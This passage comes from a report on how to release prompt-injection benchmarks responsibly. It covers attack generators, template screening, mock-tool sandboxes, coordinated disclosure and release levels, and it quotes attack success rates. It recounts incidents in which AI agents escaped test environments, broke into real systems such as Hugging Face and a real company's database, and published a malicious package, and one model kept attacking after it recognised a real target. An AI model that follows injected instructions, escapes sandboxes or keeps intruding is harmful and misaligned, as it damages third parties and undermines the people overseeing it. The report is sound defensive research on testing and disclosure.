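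The cases alone would probably help an attacker very little. Chang and colleagues started with 40 AgentDojo cases, none of which worked on GPT-5.6-Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. Within three attempts, the generator produced a variant of every case with the requested properties. Seven of the 40 variants (17.5%) then succeeded against the undefended model. Those seven are written for a simulated office, but the generator can write variants of any case that someone describes to it, so publishing it needs a stronger justification than one sentence about benefits.

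Wang, Xiang and colleagues discuss MetaPI's limitations, including its restriction to text and its reliance on language models, but not its potential for misuse. They plan to release the code, and their appendix already includes part of the instructions given to the attack-writing model. Model makers' safeguards offer limited protection. When GPT-5.6-Luna wrote the attacks, only 29% succeeded, because it often refused, while three other models each had a success rate of at least 50%.

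Withholding programs hinders research. Kurakin and colleagues had difficulty comparing their adaptive attack with earlier ones because reproducible implementations were lacking. Public code doesn't always solve this problem. *RAISED* tested its defence with a published program that optimises injections, but for most configurations the program never found a successful injection to learn from. The paper rightly says that this failure is not evidence of robustness, and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

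A reasonable default is to publish fixed text, describe how the program works and share the program itself only with vetted testers. Fixed text can still be strong, however. The seven fixed templates in *Render Before Reading*, for example, came from a search through more than 30 candidates.

### When good test cases are also good attacks

A benchmark needs realistic cases, and so does an attacker. Wang and colleagues chose StakeBench's templates by three criteria:

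- **Realism:** the text could plausibly appear in a product review or wherever else the case puts it.
- **Non-redundancy:** each template represents a meaningfully different attack.
- **Evaluability:** the agent's actions and the final state of the shop show clearly whether the attack worked.

They began with a much larger pool of templates, ran pilot tests on real agents, had a language model help rewrite the candidates, and discarded a large fraction. The pilot tests used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3.2, neither of which appears in the final results. This was good practice because it avoided tuning the templates to the models under test.

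All three criteria make sense for measurement, but the first also selects text that a shop's moderators might overlook. The pilot may also have favoured attackers. Wang and colleagues describe the surviving templates as "reliably executable on real agents", which could mean that the tests ran smoothly or that the agents tended to obey. Four of the indirect templates never worked on NanoBrowser with GPT-5, so the filter didn't require success everywhere. Still, anyone who downloads the 22 surviving templates avoids sorting through the implausible and broken candidates.

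Unrealistic templates would avoid this problem but ruin the benchmark. If the text looks out of place in a review, a detector may learn to recognise the awkwardness and miss a competent attack. It makes more sense to choose realistic templates and then decide separately which of them to publish.

### What fixed templates miss

Weak templates make defences look better than they are, and so do strong templates that nobody revises. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past defences with a previously reported attack success rate of 0%. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' revised injections did far better than the originals.

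MetaPI's results are similar. Three defences, MELON, PromptArmor and DRIFT, had reportedly kept attack success rates near zero on benchmarks such as AgentDojo. MetaPI's attacks on a simulated personal assistant succeeded 35.4%, 35.4% and 22.9% of the time against these defences, respectively, and 50.0% of the time against an undefended agent. The tasks and models changed along with the attacks, so revising the attacks doesn't explain the whole difference.

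Attackers also succeed more often when they can make more attempts. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the most robust model they tested resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the full budget. The competition shows the same effect with human attackers. Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, yet participants attacked it successfully at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

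Replaying old attacks on a new model can be especially misleading. The competition's organisers replayed its 2,679 attacks and found that 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model may well be more robust, but participants had developed some of those attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody in the competition had tried to beat Gemini 3 Pro. The organisers expect fixed benchmarks to go out of date quickly and plan to hold new competitions every quarter.

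Some comparisons exaggerate the advantage of adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports adaptive success rates from only 40 cases, in a subset that the researchers describe as vulnerable, because running every attack on every case would have cost too much. The rate across all cases is probably lower.

Adaptive attacks can do worse than fixed ones. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, this happened mostly with weak defences. The fixed attacks were blunt commands, which work well against such defences, while the generated ones were subtler. AutoDojo also had to produce new text, so it could not reuse an old attack that worked better. A tester should therefore run both and report the higher success rate for each defence.

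### A screening example

Suppose an author has 40 candidate templates. Six name live products, and five are duplicates of others. Removing these 11 leaves 29. The author runs each of the 29 templates 100 times and finds that seven are much stronger than the rest. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Set | Templates | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 7 | 700 | 420 | 60% |
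| Published | 22 | 2,200 | 220 | 10% |
| **Both** | **29** | **2,900** | **640** | **22%** |

Attacks in the published set succeed 10% of the time, compared with about 22% for the full set. Anyone who sees only the published set will therefore underestimate the success rate by more than half.

The effect on a defence's measured performance can be worse. A defence that stops all the weak attacks and none of the strong ones would cut the success rate on the published set from 10% to zero and look perfect. On the full set, 420 of the 2,900 attacks would still succeed, or about 14%.

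The author can correct the headline figure by reporting the private set's totals: seven templates, 700 runs and 420 successes. Readers can then work out the 22% themselves, and an attacker learns only that stronger templates exist. But the totals apply only to the models and defences that the author tested, so a developer with a new defence needs someone with access to the private set to run it again.

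The competition's release is similar. The organisers chose the 95 public attacks because they had failed on closed models, so a developer who tests one of those models on them should expect a score near zero and learn almost nothing. The paper partly compensates by reporting every model's score on the full set, which ranged from 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen.

Even a few duplicates can distort the average. If all five were copies of strong templates, leaving them in would raise it from 22% to about 28% without adding a new kind of attack. The six templates that name live products may be worth saving. After reporting any flaws to the vendors, the author could replace the real names and routes with invented ones, then test these templates like the other candidates.

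The author also has to choose which success rate to use, and each template's highest rate on any model is the safer choice. StakeBench's delivery-address template always failed with GPT-5 but usually worked with Gemini-2.5-Flash in the same agent, so an author who had tested only GPT-5 would have put it in the public set. Running enough tests is also safer, because a template that fails all 10 tests could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 straight failures, that limit falls to about 3%.

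## Running the attacks only against mock tools

Screening 29 templates 100 times each gives an agent 2,900 chances to follow an attacker's instructions. Testers can keep those runs harmless by using only mock tools and invented data, as long as the agent can't reach anything real. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that some of their agents could reach real systems.

### One tool call, step by step

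*NetInjectBench*, from July 2026, is a simple example of a mock test. Suppose an engineer asks its network agent why a connection keeps failing, and the support ticket supplied with the request falsely claims that a manager has approved a change to the network's settings.

1. The model reads the request, the ticket and the list of tools, then proposes a tool call. The call is a piece of text containing the tool's name and details such as which device to change.
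2. The test harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, intercepts the call. No device has changed yet, because a tool call does nothing until a program carries it out.
3. If the test includes a defence, it allows the call, blocks it or substitutes a safer one, such as fetching the device's logs.
4. The harness passes the call to a mock tool, which changes nothing. In a longer test, the mock tool also returns an invented result, such as a confirmation, so that the agent carries on.
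5. The scorer reads the log of the call, the defence's decision and the final action, and checks whether that action was unsafe in this scenario.

NetInjectBench scores only one call per run, so the mock tool's invented result hardly matters. It matters a lot in a longer test, because an agent that receives an error may try another approach.

The benchmark has six mock tools. Three read routine information, one reveals a map of the internal network, one opens a support ticket and one changes the network's settings. The researchers ran each of 80 attack scenarios on three small, locally hosted models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), for 240 runs in total. Half of the attacks are blunt instructions, and the other, stronger half imitate approvals, emergencies or vendor notices.

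Without a defence, the agents took an unsafe action in 198 runs. They changed the network's settings in 186 of these and exposed the network map in the other 12.

| Defence | Unsafe actions, weak attacks | Unsafe actions, strong attacks | Unsafe actions, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.50% | 97.50% | 82.50% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 13.45% | 37.82% | 25.63% |
| The same instructions, with a reminder after the document | 10.83% | 32.50% | 21.67% |
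| Markers around the untrusted document | 8.33% | 28.33% | 18.33% |
| A second call to the model to check the proposed action | 5.00% | 15.00% | 10.00% |
| A ban on changing settings | 5.00% | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| A check against trusted approval records | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The averages hide large differences between models. With safety instructions in the prompt, Llama took an unsafe action in 3.75% of its runs and Qwen in 63.75%.

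The ban on changing settings looks good here only because every change in these runs was malicious. In 30 further runs, the engineer wanted a change that the records showed as approved. The ban blocked all 30 changes, while the check against approval records allowed them.

That check scored perfectly against the attacks, but a correctly programmed check was bound to stop the unauthorised changes, because none of the attacks had a valid approval in the records and the attacker could not edit those records. The paper therefore limits its claim to systems whose records attackers can't alter. The result is good evidence for checking permissions outside the model, but it shows little about how well models resist injections.

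### Degrees of isolation

Test environments differ in how much working software runs behind a tool call. Researchers can answer more questions with more realistic environments, but these also give the agent more ways to do damage.

| Environment | What happens after a tool call | What the test can miss | Remaining danger during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stand-in that only logs | The harness records the call | Anything that depends on a result | Very low |
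| A simulation that keeps state | Invented records change as the agent acts | Quirks and defences of the real service | Low |
| A tool imitated by a language model | The model makes up a plausible result | Errors in the imitation | Low, though test data may go to an outside company |
| Real software in a sealed container | Actual programs run on invented data | The permissions and monitoring of a real workplace | An escape through any gap in the container |

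A simulation that keeps state can test attacks that take several steps. For example, if an agent deletes a mock email, the email is gone when the agent next opens the inbox. AgentDojo works this way. *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with three simulated phone apps, where a seller's text is published and displayed before the agent reads it.

Using a language model to imitate tools, as the 2024 system ToolEmu does, saves the work of programming each one. But the model can contradict itself, for instance by listing a file it has already reported as deleted. It may also follow the injected text, in which case the test no longer measures only the agent.

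INFUSE runs real software, and its agents can enter any shell command inside a Docker container, a sealed-off environment with its own files. Nguyen and colleagues restrict the container's network access and "sinkhole" the addresses to which the payloads send stolen data, so that the traffic never reaches them. The agents install software from sandboxed copies of the usual package sources. The commands really do change files inside the container, and only what lies outside it is fake, so this isn't mock-only execution in the strict sense.

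*EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo et al., 2026) tests office and coding agents in Windows containers with mock credentials and invented business data. Each run gets a new container, which the system destroys afterwards even if the run fails, so one attack can't affect the next. The system records which programs ran and which network connections they made. An attack counts as successful only if its effect shows up in these records, in the agent's own log or in the final state of the machine.

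Hu and colleagues saved screenshots from seven commercial apps, including Amazon and Booking, at the moment when a user would choose a product or hotel, then edited the injections into the images. The agent chooses from the edited screenshot without touching the live app. They avoided posting the injections on the real platforms because doing so could have affected shoppers and merchants who had not agreed to take part. Across the commercial and simulated apps, they produced 36,672 injected cases from 1,000 clean ones.

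Testers can often choose templates using a mock tool that only logs calls. The log can show whether a template makes a model propose a payment, and the agent has no real payment software to misuse. Testers need a real tool, such as a shell, only if their question depends on what happens after the first action.

### Agents that left their test environments

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. The environment allowed network access only for installing software packages, through an intermediary program that OpenAI hosted. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

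The fuller account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the incident a "warning shot" and attributes most of the activity to an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. In late May, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the earlier access was. The agents broke into Hugging Face the following week. A sealed environment therefore also needs people who act on signs that the seal has failed.

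The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The prompts stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In the most serious incident, the test's fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.

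According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, Anthropic later found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January 2026. The first review missed this case because it had not covered the batch of records that included it.

Anthropic considers its three original incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the open connection, but less so for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that it had reached a real system and kept attacking. A newer research model stopped when it came to the same conclusion. Anthropic rightly warns against inferring much from a comparison of three incidents.

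All of these were tests of hacking ability. The companies told the models to break into systems and switched off some safeguards. A prompt-injection test usually starts with a harmless request, so an escape is less likely. But some INFUSE payloads contain instructions to gain extra privileges or disable security controls. A highly capable agent that follows these instructions is attempting an intrusion from inside the test environment and may be skilled enough to escape.

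A container that was secure enough for last year's models may therefore fail with newer ones. The package source needs particular attention because it was the only network route OpenAI had left open, and many coding benchmarks need a package source. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI has since changed its network so that breaking into one workload can't by itself give access to the internet or internal systems. Smaller teams will need similar protection if OpenAI is right that other models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities.

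### Checks before the first run

Most test environments are more likely to fail through an oversight than through a brilliant escape.

| Possible failure | Check |
|---|---|
| A real key in the settings | Build the environment from a clean copy, use only invented keys, and keep the key that pays for the model outside it |
| A working outbound address | Try to reach the internet from inside by every available route, including the package installer |
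| An invented name that belongs to someone | Look up every company, web address and software package named in the test |
| Test content that strangers can read | Open each page and repository while logged out |
| A tool that silently reaches a live service | Make a missing mock tool cause an error, and compare the network records with the tool log |
| Leftovers from an earlier run | Create a new environment each time |

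Forgotten keys are especially dangerous in this kind of test because many payloads are designed to find them. Some of INFUSE's data-theft attacks search for access keys and for passwords stored in a computer's settings. If a tester leaves a real key there and the outbound block also fails, a successful attack will steal it.

The check on names would have revealed the matching website in Anthropic's most serious incident. Package names need the same check. In another incident, an invented document included instructions for employees to install a package that did not exist. Claude published a malicious package under that name in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

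Public test content is easy to overlook because it does no harm inside the test. Khan's mirror project had no live target, but the person who apparently copied his text could see it.

These checks can still miss something, so someone should also watch the runs and be able to stop them. Fortune (2026) reports that Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, was concerned that Anthropic's tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. Anthropic agrees that such monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had stated clearly which systems were part of the test. Clear limits in the prompt take almost no effort to add, but a model may not follow them, so they can't replace a closed connection.

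### Whether success against mock tools predicts success against real ones

A successful mock test shows that the injected text can make the model propose a harmful action. The action may still fail in a real system, and mock tests often make it look easier than it is.

NetInjectBench's harness, for example, is more lenient than a real network would be, because it fixes errors in a model's output before scoring the intended action. Without a defence, about 77% of the models' outputs across all scenarios needed some repair, often because the model had used the wrong name for a device or setting. Real equipment might have rejected some of the same calls, although an agent that received an error could have corrected itself and tried again.

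EvoRiskBench runs its agents unattended, so Kuang and colleagues switched off the prompts that ask a user to approve an action. Attacks succeeded in 1,517 of 4,050 runs (37.46%), but a careful user might have refused some of those actions. They had also kept only cases that worked in at least two of three trial runs, which favours attacks suited to their environment. They acknowledge that their sandbox may not capture the complexity of a real workplace.

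Changing only the agent can make most attacks fail. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded with INFUSE's simple research agent and replayed them in two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Part of this drop may be chance, since an attack that works once can fail on a second try with the same agent. The replay also changed nothing else, so it doesn't show how many attacks would still work in a real company's systems.

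DIBench provides some evidence that a simpler test can approximate a more complex one. With one pairing of agent and model, injections steered the choice to the attacker's product in up to 52.2% of runs on edited screenshots and up to 49.8% of runs in simulated apps. The tasks were different, so the close match may be partly luck. Neither test shows whether a real shop would let a seller post the injected text.

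Mock tests can also make a system look safer than it is. NetInjectBench can't detect an attack in which a harmless first step, such as reading a log, brings in malicious text that affects the next step. A harness that records only tool calls will miss data that leaves some other way, for example when a chat program automatically loads something from the web. Limits on a test can be mistaken for resistance to attack. INFUSE's lowest attack success rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs that a spending cap cut short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating it as a sign of robustness.

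Whether a model treats a test as real may also affect its behavior. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise because the prompt had described the exercise as a simulation. An agent given obviously fake tools may likewise obey an injection that it would resist in a real mailbox. It may instead behave more carefully than usual because it suspects a test. A tester can reduce both effects by making the invented data and results believable.

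A reviewer shouldn't use a mock success rate as S in the formula for added harm, because S is the success rate against real targets. Suppose a template makes a model propose a payment in 40% of mock runs (all numbers here are invented). If the real payment system would accept half of those calls, and one agent in four can pay without asking anyone, the real success rate is 5% (0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25). This estimate assumes that the obstacles are independent and that the attacker finds no route that the test missed. It is a better starting point than 40%, but the reviewer should also try higher values.

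### What isolation can't prevent

Like StakeBench's sandbox, mock tools prevent harm during the test but don't change what a reader can do with the published text. Hu and colleagues avoided posting their injections on a shopping platform, but a dishonest seller could put the same kind of text in a real product title.

More realistic testing can make the published text more useful to an attacker. An attack that worked against a mock tool may fail against a real one, so an attacker who copies it still has to test it. EvoRiskBench's cases have passed repeated trials on real software, and the benchmark tests them with Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, which people use outside the laboratory. Kuang and colleagues plan to remove working credentials and other sensitive details of their environment before release. That protects their own systems but doesn't make the wording of the attacks less effective.

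Releasing a benchmark with its mock tools and no connection to real services does reduce the risk of accidents after publication.

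## Deciding what to release, to whom and when

A benchmark release can contain templates, finished cases, logs, scores and a program that generates new attacks, and authors can decide on each separately. They cannot recall a file once strangers have copied it, so authors who are unsure should release less at first and add more later.

### Five levels of release

| What the author releases | What an attacker still has to do | What an honest researcher loses |
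|---|---|---|
| Everything, including any attack generator | Get access to a target and run the program on it | Little at first, but public cases lose value as developers tune their products to them |
| Fixed cases only | Adapt a case to a real target | Fresh attacks for testing a new defence |
| Sanitised examples, with totals for the full set | Write and test working text | The means to check the totals |
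| The full set, to approved applicants | Deceive the gatekeeper or find a leaked copy | Time, and sometimes access |
| Scores from a private test set that its owners run | Build the attack from scratch | Independence from the owners |

Wang, Xiang and colleagues have chosen the most open option for MetaPI. They plan to release the program, its prompts, its settings and the code that connects it to three existing benchmarks. Both developers and attackers could then use it to generate new attacks.

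DIBench is mostly a fixed set. Hu and colleagues provide each clean screen with its altered versions and notes on where the injected text goes. To reuse the injected text on another product listing, an attacker would have to adapt the wording.

Sanitised examples protect little if the author also releases the means of making new ones. *REPRO* (2026) describes a program that evolves jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce something it would normally refuse. Most of the printed examples have placeholders instead of harmful goals, and the researchers withhold the full collection of attacks. But they release the code and point out that practitioners can use it to generate their own collections, which an attacker who can pay to run it can also do.

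The effect of gated release depends on who is given access. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how models' safeguards hold up over long conversations, withholds the exact prompts that worked but offers them to researchers on request. Young and Moody will give their prompts to "bona fide researchers" but don't define the term. An academic email address is easy to check, but requiring one would exclude independent testers and many small companies, and an attacker might use a stolen one.

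A gate can also lead to more harm than open release if it keeps out too many developers. In the earlier calculation for the generic template, which used invented numbers, 200 would-be attackers cause $6,000 of harm if nobody releases it. If an open release leads developers to cut the success rate from 2% to 1%, the harm falls to $3,200, even though more people build an attack. If a gate admits only 10 of the attackers, but so few developers that the success rate only falls to 1.8%, the harm is $5,418. The gate is the better choice if open release would do little for defences. If the success rate stayed at 2% either way, the harm would be $6,400 with open release and $6,020 with the gate.

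The most restrictive option is a private test set. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes one. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tested eight models on 264 harmful requests, first as written and then rewritten as jailbreaks. The average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons shows the attacks, the code and the full records only to authorised auditors and researchers. Keeping the test private also stops developers from training their models on it.

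Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't check the records to find out why three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. The models may have been robust, or they may have misunderstood the rewritten prompts. The automated judges, whose error rate was above MLCommons's target, may also have made mistakes. AILuminate, a related MLCommons benchmark, offers a sensible compromise by dividing its prompts into a public practice set and a private official one.

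A more general objection is that authors and vendors can use restrictions to hide embarrassing results. *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, by the research group TAIRC, acknowledges this concern and recommends a public report, a restricted technical record and, where necessary, a separate package for the vendor. The public report should identify the affected version or type of system and describe the failure. It should also state whether the attack completed an action or a control stopped it, whether anyone reproduced the result, and whether the vendor has fixed the problem. This answers much of the objection because readers learn that the failure happened, but they still need an independent reviewer with access to the restricted record to confirm that the test was fair.

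### The MLCommons policy

MLCommons published its release policy with the jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. It distinguishes information that merely documents a weakness from information that materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources someone needs to exploit it. The decision also depends on the likely consequences and on four properties of the weakness:

- **Severity:** how much harm an attack could do
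- **Transferability:** whether the attack works on other systems
- **Scalability:** how cheaply someone could repeat it
- **Patchability:** whether anyone can fix the weakness wherever it occurs

Maple and colleagues treated each release as irreversible and judged it by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. They consulted outside experts, who sometimes argued for more openness. Child-safety specialists advised that publishing individual models' results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it, and MLCommons expects to publish them.

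For now it withholds each model's results for individual types of harm, partly because they aren't accurate enough. The benchmark has only 24 original requests for each type, and the judges' yes-or-no verdicts aren't enough to calculate a full margin of error. Inaccuracy is a good reason to withhold a score even when it would be useless to attackers, since a wrong score could damage a vendor or reassure its users without cause.

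MLCommons wrote the policy for jailbreaks that a person types in a single message, and the benchmark doesn't cover agents with tools. The policy lists reusable templates among the details to withhold, so a literal reading would keep almost any attack template private. That suits jailbreaks, because the text is nearly the whole attack and anyone can paste it into a chat window. An injection also needs a carrier, a route to the target and a tool that can do damage, so the policy's underlying question is a better guide for injections than its list.

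Suppose one author has a generic injection template that has ordinary success rates and closely resembles templates that are already public. Another has a payload that makes a named invoice assistant pay the wrong account.

| | Generic template | Payload for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect on an attacker's effort** | Small, since similar text is easy to find | Large, since it supplies the target, the route and the wording |
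| **Severity** | Depends on the goal and the agent's tools | High, since the assistant can move money |
| **Transferability** | Possibly many agents, but unreliably | Low beyond this product |
| **Scalability** | Cheap to send widely, with many failures | Cheap to send to every customer of the product |
| **Patchability** | Partial, through training and tighter permissions | Good, if the vendor can restrict payments |
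| **Decision** | Publish the fixed text, without a ranking or generator | Report it privately and withhold it until the vendor fixes the flaw |

The policy doesn't weight the four properties, and patchability can support either releasing or withholding. A weakness that nobody can fully fix stays open for longer, which is a reason to withhold the generic template, but delay also achieves less when no complete fix is coming. The decision is easier for the payload, because waiting gives the vendor time to close the flaw.

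A generic template is difficult to judge by its worst realistic harm, because someone could insert almost any goal into it. That standard alone would block nearly every release, so an author also has to consider how likely the misuse is, as the formula for added harm does. Gated release would be safer for a template that worked against the most robust models.

### The order of coordinated disclosure

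An author with a product-specific payload has to protect it before reporting it, since the Cline attacker apparently copied text from a researcher's public test project. A sensible order is:

1. **Test in private.** Keep the payload, the logs and the copy of the product in a private repository. On GitHub, a fork (a linked copy) of a public project is public too, so make a separate private copy.
2. **Find out who can fix the problem.** The product's maker can change what the agent may read and do. The model's maker can train it to resist the text. Both may need a report.
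3. **Send a private report.** TAIRC suggests the smallest complete package that lets the recipient reproduce the flaw, with dates, affected versions and an explanation of its severity. Add the date on which you intend to publish.
4. **Follow up through another channel.** Keep a dated record of each attempt.
5. **Test the fix.** Cline believed it had replaced all its exposed credentials, but one still worked.
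6. **Publish the finding.** Decide separately whether readers need the payload.

The time between reporting an attack to vendors and publishing it varies widely. *PrompTrend* (2025), which gathers attacks from online communities, reported the most serious ones to vendors within 48 hours of discovery and then waited 90 days before publishing. But the attacks came from public sources, so the delay could not keep them from people who already used those communities.

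Other vendors had much less time. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) describes an attack on five guards, which are programs that screen a model's text for safety. The researchers notified the vendors in October 2026 and published the same month, before any had responded. A few weeks without a reply is weak evidence that a vendor will do nothing.

Notifying vendors does little good if the attack text comes out before they can act. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reports that the researchers contacted OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026. Disclosure was still under way when they submitted the paper, yet they were already providing a database of attack features and prompt templates.

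A researcher who writes a generic injection template can send it to the main model makers in advance and tell them the fixed publication date, but shouldn't delay publication until there is a complete fix.

Some researchers do not notify any vendors. *ADVERSA* contacted none because the general techniques were already well known, but withheld the exact prompts because they could help attackers. Both decisions may be right. Still, prompts useful enough to withhold are probably worth sending to the companies whose models they worked against.

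### When a vendor doesn't answer or won't fix the behaviour

If a developer doesn't respond, the report may never have reached the right person. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack that uses ciphers to get around a model's safety rules. The researchers wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, but received no meaningful feedback. They found no other channel for reporting jailbreaks, so they emailed safety researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers, and one answered. OpenAI's support staff thanked them and passed on their report.

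An author who has tried several channels without success can ask a national computer-emergency team to contact the vendor. If that fails too, the author can reasonably publish on the date given in the report. Waiting indefinitely leaves users exposed to anyone who has already found the flaw. This happened with Cline, which later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

The warning should contain what users need to protect themselves. Khan advised Cline's users to turn off automatic updates and its maintainers to restrict the agent's tools. His article also printed the injection, which neither group needed to see to follow his advice. Leaving it out might have slowed some attackers, though a skilled attacker could have written a similar injection from the rest of the description.

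A vendor may also reply that the behaviour is intended. Constantin reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (2026) that the researcher Johann Rehberger got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, each of which began with a request to summarise a web page. Anthropic told him the agent was working as designed, and he published his findings.

If the vendor says it won't fix the problem, the main reason to wait is gone, but the payload still isn't safe to print. The author should ask the vendor which settings or precautions it expects users to rely on, then publish its reply alongside the conditions under which the attack works. The vendor may have a reasonable case that the risk comes with a useful feature, but users need to know about the risk to decide whether to accept it.

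### Agents, detectors and training data

Publishing a payload on a web page can expose working agents to it. Unit 42 addresses this danger in two notes at the top of its article on real injections. It recommends that people not have an AI agent read the page, and it tells agents to treat the contents as educational, ignore the commands and avoid certain links.

The advice to people is useful, but the note to agents is unlikely to help much because it is itself an instruction in a web page. Only agents that obey such instructions need the note, and they may obey the payload instead. Leaving out the working text is more reliable.

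Repositories can be more dangerous than articles because a coding agent asked to install a benchmark might read the payloads while it has access to real files and passwords. Authors can reduce this risk by keeping payloads out of the installation instructions and storing them in an encrypted archive that opens only inside the test environment.

Educational examples also make real attacks harder to find. They made up most of the initial matches in Google's web scan, so the researchers needed further filtering and human review.

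A company with a cruder filter may block useful articles, or its staff may start to ignore the alerts. Authors could mark their examples with an agreed label, but attackers could copy the label to get past any filter that lets labelled text through. Printing fewer complete payloads avoids this problem.

Published cases can also enter training data and make a model's later score on them misleading. To reduce this risk, AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, asks people to redistribute its data only in encrypted form. Wang, Xiang and colleagues follow this request in MetaPI, which downloads AppWorld from its original source instead of including a readable copy. Encryption with a published key or password can stop automated collection, but anyone who wants the text can still decrypt it.

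Patrick Fussell, who leads adversary simulation at IBM, argues in *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that models trained on published attacks help less skilled people carry them out. Attackers used to need time to learn a technique, and defenders could use that delay. He expects researchers to share more of their best work in vetted private groups, which would make it harder for newcomers to learn and for security teams to rely on public research.

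Fussell's argument is plausible, but he offers no measurements. He also counts it as a benefit that private techniques would keep working for longer, which helps professional testers but not the people whose systems remain vulnerable.

### Judging an ethics statement

Authors often recognise that their work could be misused but do little about it. Happe and Cito's *Recognition Without Mitigation* examines 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on AI agents built for hacking. Of these, 57% acknowledged the potential for misuse, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access or giving defenders advice specific to AI attacks, while 91% described protections for the experiment itself. Nine papers reported bypassing a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the model's provider.

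The audit excludes benchmarks, so its percentages may not apply to collections of injections, but the same gap can appear there. A reviewer can look for it by checking what evidence supports each claim.

| Claim | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tests harmed nobody | Mock tools, invented data and records of network traffic | A statement that the research is defensive |
| The release is hard to reuse | A serious attempt to adapt it that failed | The sandbox that contained the tests |
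| Similar examples are already public | A link to the closest one, with results for both on the same models | A citation for the general kind of attack |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A specific misuse, the people it could harm and the reason for accepting it | A sentence acknowledging dual use |

The NeurIPS conference's checklist requires authors to say whether their paper describes safeguards for responsibly releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. This requirement applies to data as well as models, so it covers a template library better than the conference's code of ethics does.

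Hu and colleagues support releasing DIBench, but most of their explanation is about the precautions they took during testing. Their only safeguards for the release itself are documentation and a statement that the benchmark is for measurement and defence research.

The checklist makes it easy to answer "yes". Its guidance lists usage guidelines as an example of a safeguard, alongside access restrictions and safety filters, and authors are expected to make a good-faith effort. A reviewer should therefore read the explanation and not rely on the "yes".

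MetaPI addresses misuse in an appendix, not in its main discussion of limitations. Wang, Xiang and colleagues report that they ran every attack on synthetic data in benchmark environments, without real accounts. They also argue that the attacks are tied to particular benchmark tasks and come as part of an evaluation suite, not as a standalone tool. This argument is fair for the finished attacks, but it doesn't cover the program that writes them.

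Young and Moody, whose prompts were already public, prohibit harmful uses in their ethics statement, even those the licence permits. They ask anyone who is unsure to contact them first, and acknowledge that a licence can't anticipate every situation and that they rely on users' good faith.

Licences and intended-use notices mainly influence people who would behave responsibly anyway. They may discourage a company from careless use, or give a hosting site grounds to remove a copy, but a criminal can ignore them. Removal has limits too. Young and Moody promise to delete an original author's prompts within 30 days if that author objects, but they can't delete copies others have downloaded.

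Conference rules may not improve the evidence. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences and found that all six reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, but only USENIX Security and IEEE S&P always require an ethics section. They worry that authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing possible harms without preventing them. They also want authors to explain how better models could change the risk, which only two of the 54 papers did with misuse in mind.

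A short statement can cover all four claims in the table. For a set of 22 generic templates, it might read:

> Every test used mock tools and invented data, and our network records show no outside traffic. The release contains fixed text, with no generator and no success rates for individual templates. We tried to adapt the templates to a different agent and failed. The closest public examples, which we link, performed about as well on the same models. Someone could still fill in the blanks with a harmful goal and send the result to a poorly protected agent. We accept that risk because small developers have no comparable test.

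A reviewer can check the first three sentences and dispute the last two.
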